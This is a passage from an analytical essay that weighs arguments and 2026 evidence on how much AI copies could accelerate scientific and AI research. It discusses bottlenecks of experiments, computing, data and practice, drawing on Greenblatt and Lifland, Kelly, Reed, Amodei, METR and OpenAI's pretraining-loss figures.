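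Other problems look just as sequential but aren't. Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps pairs of cups 1,600 times. To find the ball, it seems that you have to follow every swap in order. But 16 copies could take 100 swaps each. A copy that handles the last hundred doesn't know where the ball will be when its part begins, but there are only three possibilities, so it can work out the result for all of them. The copies then combine their results in pairs. For *N* swaps and *w* copies, the number of steps is roughly:

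*N*/*w* + log₂ *w*

That is 100 + 4 = 104 steps instead of 1,600. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that this kind of speedup is possible for any task that consists of tracking changes among a limited set of states. They also prove that a single agent can always do a team's work in about as many steps as the team takes in total, so a team can finish much sooner but can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor.

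Copies can try the same trick on the book. Each of 2,000 copies gets one page and asks the holder of the page it points to where that page leads. Every copy then knows the page two steps ahead of its own. They repeat this with the new destinations and know the page four steps ahead. After ten rounds every copy, including the one with page 1, knows the page 1,024 steps ahead. This takes about 40,000 messages, compared with about a thousand for following the chain. Nearly all of the answers are useless. The method also slows down badly if many pages point to the same page, because one copy then has to answer everyone. This is consistent with the worst-case result.

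In many real projects, agents can't prepare later steps in advance because those steps aren't known yet. A chemist can't prepare for every possible result of an experiment if the result determines which experiment is worth inventing next. In that case, only a faster mind or a faster laboratory speeds up the work.

Sequential reasoning can also take far less computation than many separate attempts. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the problem of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. For some networks, it takes exponentially many short chains of reasoning, with their answers put to a vote, to match one long chain. Experiments with several language models confirmed the advantage.

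A maze roughly illustrates why. Suppose the route has 20 forks with two exits each, and every wrong exit soon comes to a dead end. A mind with little time can guess a route but not turn back, so it succeeds about once in a million (2²⁰) tries. A mind with more time can back out of each dead end and needs at most 20 corrections. With those 20 corrections, one mind achieves about as much as a million copies that each guess once. If the copies could tell one another which exits had failed, they would need far fewer guesses, but they would then be working in sequence too.

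### Work that divides well

Teams of agents can still complete large pieces of work. Mediratta and colleagues mention proof search, in which agents that know about one another have worked together at scale. Although each step of a proof rests on earlier ones, mathematicians can often break a theorem into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it. An agent can prove the fifth lemma while others are still working on the first four, because it only has to know what those lemmas state.

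This avoids most of the problems the pairs of programmers had. A formal statement of a lemma specifies exactly what an agent must deliver, so two agents can't interpret it differently, as the two instances of Grok-3 did with their coordinates. Any correct proof will do, and the other agents never have to read it. A proof checker can test each piece separately, so a mistake in one doesn't spread to the rest. If two agents prove the same lemma in different ways, the team can discard one proof instead of merging them.

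Programmers can arrange some of their work like this by agreeing in advance on what each part of a program will receive and return, and by writing tests for each part. In the complementary cases, 53% of the failures came from changes that merged cleanly but used inconsistent names, function calls or data formats. One agent could write an agreement on these points in a few minutes before the others began, but this is much harder if nobody yet knows what the parts should be.

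Somebody has to divide the theorem into lemmas that are all true and each easier to prove than the whole, and this may take the deepest thought in the project. If one lemma turns out to be false, the agents who relied on it may have to wait for a new plan, and some of their finished proofs may become useless.

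## A research company staffed by 200,000 fast copies

A team proving lemmas needs only a proof checker to test its work. AI research takes longer to test, because researchers usually have to train a model to see whether an idea works. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland asked how much faster an AI company would progress if copies of its own models did this research.

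They compare three imaginary companies that have the same total amount of computing, ten million chip-years each.

| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers | Quality of staff | H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above today's median | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like a leading AI company's | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class | 200,000 |

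AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI model, each as good as the best human researchers and able to do 50 years of human work in one year. That factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working day and night and an allowance for better coordination, so the copies would run at most about 17 times as fast as a human.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should also progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times faster.

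It is hard to believe that SlowCorp, with one week and no outstanding researchers, would do nearly as well as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects automated research to change little therefore has to explain why 50 times less working time would be so damaging when 50 times more would hardly help.

### Fifty times the staff, three times the labour

NormalCorp has only five times SlowCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for crowding. As a company grows, its researchers duplicate more of one another's work and spend more time coordinating, so they assume that useful labour grows as a power of the number of staff. They use an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000:

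5^0.7 ≈ 3.1

50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

The larger staff therefore roughly triples useful labour in both steps. The extra working time multiplies it by another 50, for a combined factor of about 160.

Speed therefore accounts for most of AutomatedCorp's advantage. If the company used the same computing power to run ten million copies at human speed, it would have 2,500 times NormalCorp's staff but only about ten times its useful labour. This comparison ignores the extra hardware needed to run copies faster, but the extra would have to be very large to cancel the advantage of speed.

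Progress doesn't rise in proportion to labour, because researchers also need computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model by Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With the same computing and 160 times the labour, progress would be about 16 times faster. This fits the guess of 10 to 20 but doesn't independently support it, because both come from Greenblatt. The formula also assumes the symmetry in question, since its exponents stay the same however much labour a company has.

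### Whether gaining labour helps as much as losing it hurts

A farmer who grows wheat with land and water would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the water, but wouldn't gain much from a hundred times more. AI companies may be in a similar position. They presumably hire people and buy chips until another dollar spent on either brings the same benefit, and their methods suit that balance. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this objection and doubt that it matters much. The computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve or so years before they wrote, with no obvious point at which one input stopped being useful. Companies also can't pay for researchers who think 50 times faster, so they haven't been able to adjust speed to its best level.

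But that growth was gradual, and researchers had time to adapt their methods. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500, and most of its staff wouldn't know how to use them. If AI research had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions, people would have learned to train models in a day and to automate much of the tuning. A SlowCorp with those methods would be closer to NormalCorp, so the same argument would imply a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

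AutomatedCorp has the opposite problem. It has only one chip per researcher, and running the researcher takes a fifth of that chip. Greenblatt and Lifland expect experiments to need much less compute by then. They suggest that training a model of about GPT-4's level might take 15,000 chip-hours, so about a hundred researchers pooling their chips could do it in a subjective week.

That week lasts less than three and a half hours in real time, so the training would have to be spread over thousands of chips. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such difficulties, but a real company couldn't. Beyond the critical batch size, extra chips hardly shorten a training run. If a large run still took two months in real time, more than eight years of AutomatedCorp's working time would pass before it finished.

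Because of this waiting, slowing the staff's thinking changes a project's length more than speeding up their thinking by the same factor. Suppose a project at NormalCorp is half thinking and half waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. If the staff thought 50 times more slowly, the project would take 25.5 times as long, but if they thought 50 times faster, they would finish it only 1.96 times as fast.

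Greenblatt and Lifland answer this too by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. The aliens could make the same argument about a company with faster staff, and they would be right to expect a large gain, because that company would be like one of ours. We should expect a large gain as well, unless we have reason to think that faster thinking stops being useful at about human speed.

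This is a good answer to someone who simply assumes that we are near a limit, but we do have some idea of where we are. In the example above, waiting takes up half of our time and only 2% of the aliens', and a company can measure how long its researchers wait. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that such an analysis would be reliable without experiments that vary the amount of labour. Their doubt is reasonable, because researchers who could think much more might choose different experiments.

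The argument also assumes that the copies are varied enough to find the best ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland say that AI researchers could each match any human researcher and still do worse as a group because they think too much alike. A thousand teams of copies might make the same twenty discoveries fifty times each. If 200,000 copies had no more variety than 4,000 people, the only gain would come from speed, and Greenblatt's formula would give 50^0.55, or about 9 times faster progress instead of 16. If they had the variety of 400 people, progress would be about 3.5 times faster.

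### Kelly's case against thinking alone

Kevin Kelly, who helped found the magazine *Wired*, argues in *Thinkism* (The Technium) that people who expect a superhuman AI to solve everything at once confuse intelligence with work. He calls their mistake "thinkism", the belief that thinking well enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it.

Kelly argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading every paper on the subject, because the papers don't contain all the necessary data. Somebody has to do more experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. A faster mind doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run quickly, but scientists have to check them against the real process, which can't be sped up in the same way. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

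The collider example goes too far, because existing data can contain discoveries nobody has noticed. But the rest of the argument is hard to rebut for questions about the physical world. If two theories both fit every measurement made so far, no amount of thought can show which is true. Kelly accepts that AI could speed up discovery significantly, but denies that the results would be immediate.

Suppose 20% of a project's time is spent thinking and 80% is spent waiting for one experiment after another. An infinitely fast mind would cut the thinking time to zero but finish the project only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. With that much time to think, though, it could also plan its experiments better. If it needed only half as many, the project would take 40% of the original time.

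| Experiments still needed | Speedup with infinitely fast thinking |
| --- | --- |
| All of them | 1.25 |
| Half | 2.5 |
| A quarter | 5 |
| One in sixteen | 20 |

Even a project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments could progress 20 times faster if researchers could avoid fifteen of every sixteen experiments. Running some experiments at the same time would also save time, but not computing or equipment. The number of experiments a project really needs matters more here than how fast the researchers think.

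For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers, who expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck. But they also thought AI could learn much more from the same computing power by designing better experiments, running them at a smaller scale and choosing projects more carefully. They estimated the overall gain at 2 to 20 times. AI research is unusually suited to this because researchers can often use a small model to find out whether an idea is worth testing on a large one, whereas a biologist can't shorten a two-year study of ageing by running it at a smaller scale.

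### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes an argument related to Kelly's, but about skills rather than facts. Reed argues that even if AI systems automated all of AI research, they would not soon become better than people at everything, because getting good at most things takes practice.

AI models learned to program from an enormous amount of code written by people, and code is itself text. For most other jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record it. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. A learning algorithm that needs a thousandth of the data doesn't help if there is no data.

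The company could try to simulate the practice, but Reed thinks its AI systems would have no way of knowing whether the simulation was right. He points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that SWE-bench's automatic graders accept. A company that kept improving its models against such tests could mistake higher scores for greater skill. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

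Some of the information doesn't exist until somebody acts. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product they haven't been offered, and the customers may not know themselves. Reed illustrates this with a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within minutes.

This argument could be right even if AutomatedCorp made progress in AI research 20 times faster. The company would have much better learning algorithms but might still be unable to run a hospital. Reed considers the reply that the company could build a system that learns quickly once deployed, but he doubts that anyone could develop such a system without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

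Reed says that parts of his case are guesses, and how far skills transfer between jobs is an open question. He may also underestimate how much practice copies could get at once. A company could put a million copies into a million workplaces and pool what they learned, as Cursor does with its coding model. This would work well for jobs that show their results within hours, but would help much less when the results take years.

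### A country of geniuses and what limits it

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The instances can order materials, control laboratory equipment and direct human assistants. Amodei rejects both the idea that AI would transform everything in days and the idea that greater intelligence would add very little.

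Amodei asks how much further intelligence would help when other things are in short supply, much as an air force with plenty of pilots may be short of planes. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Physicists have many theories of particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
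- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however intelligent they are.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people limit what anyone can do, for example in clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, and computing takes some energy.

Most of these limits would loosen over time. A shortage of data would slow the geniuses at first, but they could design an instrument that collects more, or an experiment on cells to replace a slower one on animals.

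Amodei expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

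This is a better reply to Kelly than a general appeal to intelligence, because it points to discoveries that could have come sooner if somebody had made the right connection. But the examples are all successes picked with hindsight. A scientist who makes two great discoveries may have had an exceptional laboratory as well as exceptional ability. CRISPR may also have been delayed partly because researchers needed more data on bacterial genomes.

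Amodei says he is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same rate. A treatment that needs four successive six-month rounds of animal experiments takes at least two years, however many geniuses work on it. In ten years, they could develop a thousand such treatments in parallel. As in Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, a longer period leaves room for much more parallel work.

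### Fast fields and slow ones

Recent results in software security and mathematics show what AI can do when a problem requires no physical experiments. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for serious software flaws overnight. By morning they had a complete, working attack. They did not have to wait for laboratory experiments, because a computer can test such an attack.

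METR also quotes Anthropic's account of how it obtained its result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR warns that such accounts can leave out the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

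METR compared changes in the rate of public discoveries across whole fields up to August 2026 and found the sharpest rise in discoveries of security flaws. In OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, 6 flaws were disclosed in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of the 39. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose much more slowly.

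Mathematics also seemed to have sped up, although METR found this harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, but that doesn't measure their quality. METR counted three problems on well-known lists of open problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions.

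METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has kept improving at about its usual rate, even though a computer can test a change to it by playing thousands of games. Quick, automatic tests therefore can't fully explain why some fields are moving faster. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on looking for security flaws, that AI models may be better at some kinds of problem, or that AI companies may keep their improvements secret. Stockfish may also have few easy improvements left after years of competition, while old software still contains plenty of bugs.

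Most scientists do work that a computer can't check. METR points out that physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge one another's work qualitatively, and that fields with a single measure of progress are mostly those where results are easy to check. The comparison therefore gives little information about laboratory science. If AI produces hypotheses faster than a laboratory can test them, adding AI scientists would mostly lengthen the queue for equipment.

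### An AI company that may already be speeding up

AutomatedCorp is imaginary, but AI companies already use their models for research. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in its *Technical primer* that AI agents write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

METR investigated how much this had sped up Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them. Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the change. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version.

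A doubling of the overall pace of AI progress would mean that AI is multiplying researchers' labour by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the increase in labour from the increase in progress. A model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that computing. If the speed-up came entirely from better algorithms, they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

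Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day outside, rather than to a team ten times as large, because ten people don't do ten times as much as one. If useful labour grows with the number of people raised to the power 0.3, Greenblatt and Lifland's exponent for large companies, a tenfold increase in labour would take more than 2,000 times as many people.

Under the same square-root rule, AutomatedCorp's 160 times more labour would make progress in algorithms about 13 times faster. Anthropic's experience would then support part of the symmetry argument, because a large gain in labour sped up progress while training computing kept growing at the same rate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that this counts against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, on which extra labour barely helps. It doesn't count against the milder view that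 computing would limit the speedup to several times today's pace, because a company can double its speed well before it reaches that limit.

Extra computing may explain part of the acceleration, which would weaken even this support. Tadepalli points out that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments. In the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, progress triples if labour and experiment computing both triple. If computing stayed the same, labour would have to rise more than sevenfold to triple progress. After allowing for extra computing, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

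The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that AI's help may not be the main reason Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast. OpenAI's models sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and nobody credited that to AIs doing research. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and could be the result of the same change in training methods. This explanation is simple and fits the public scores, though METR had access to internal evidence that outsiders can't examine.

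There is also direct evidence that AI models are still weak at inventing training techniques, an important part of the job. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique as good as a recently published one that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of its benefit, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. The test covered only one technique, but it suggests that today's copies are further from AutomatedCorp's world-class researchers than their programming skill implies.

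Progress may come mainly from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. Copies could do a lot of the work of improving data, since much of it involves selecting and cleaning existing text. But if future progress depends on data about work that nobody has recorded, thinking faster won't supply it, as Reed argues.

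### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published another kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026) released the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants AI companies to use loss as a common measure for safety standards.

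Two days later, METR analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own software. METR left an internal model out of the trend it fitted. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster.

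This doesn't mean that research became seven times faster. Suppose researchers make steady progress but their company doesn't train a large new model for two years. If it then releases models over the next six months that use all the ideas from the whole period, two and a half years of research will appear in half a year, and the loss will fall five times faster than the research advanced.

The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks something like this happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then also use computing it hadn't previously put into pretraining. On this account, ordinary human research could explain much of the drop.

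The measurements are also uncertain. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of unseen text for the test, and that some newer models divide text into tokens differently from the oldest ones. He doubts that these problems caused the break but can't rule it out.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In that stage, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A company could therefore make great progress with almost no change in its loss.

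The reverse may have happened in 2026, because the sharp break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the broader indexes of what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's 5 December hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so the indexes may not reflect an improvement in the underlying model.

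The figures show that OpenAI's newest models predict its code much better than those from a year ago, but not whether people or AI systems had the ideas behind the improvement, or how much of it came from extra computing. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027. To show whether that burst had already begun in 2026, OpenAI would have to publish how much computing each model used and which improvements its AI systems had found.
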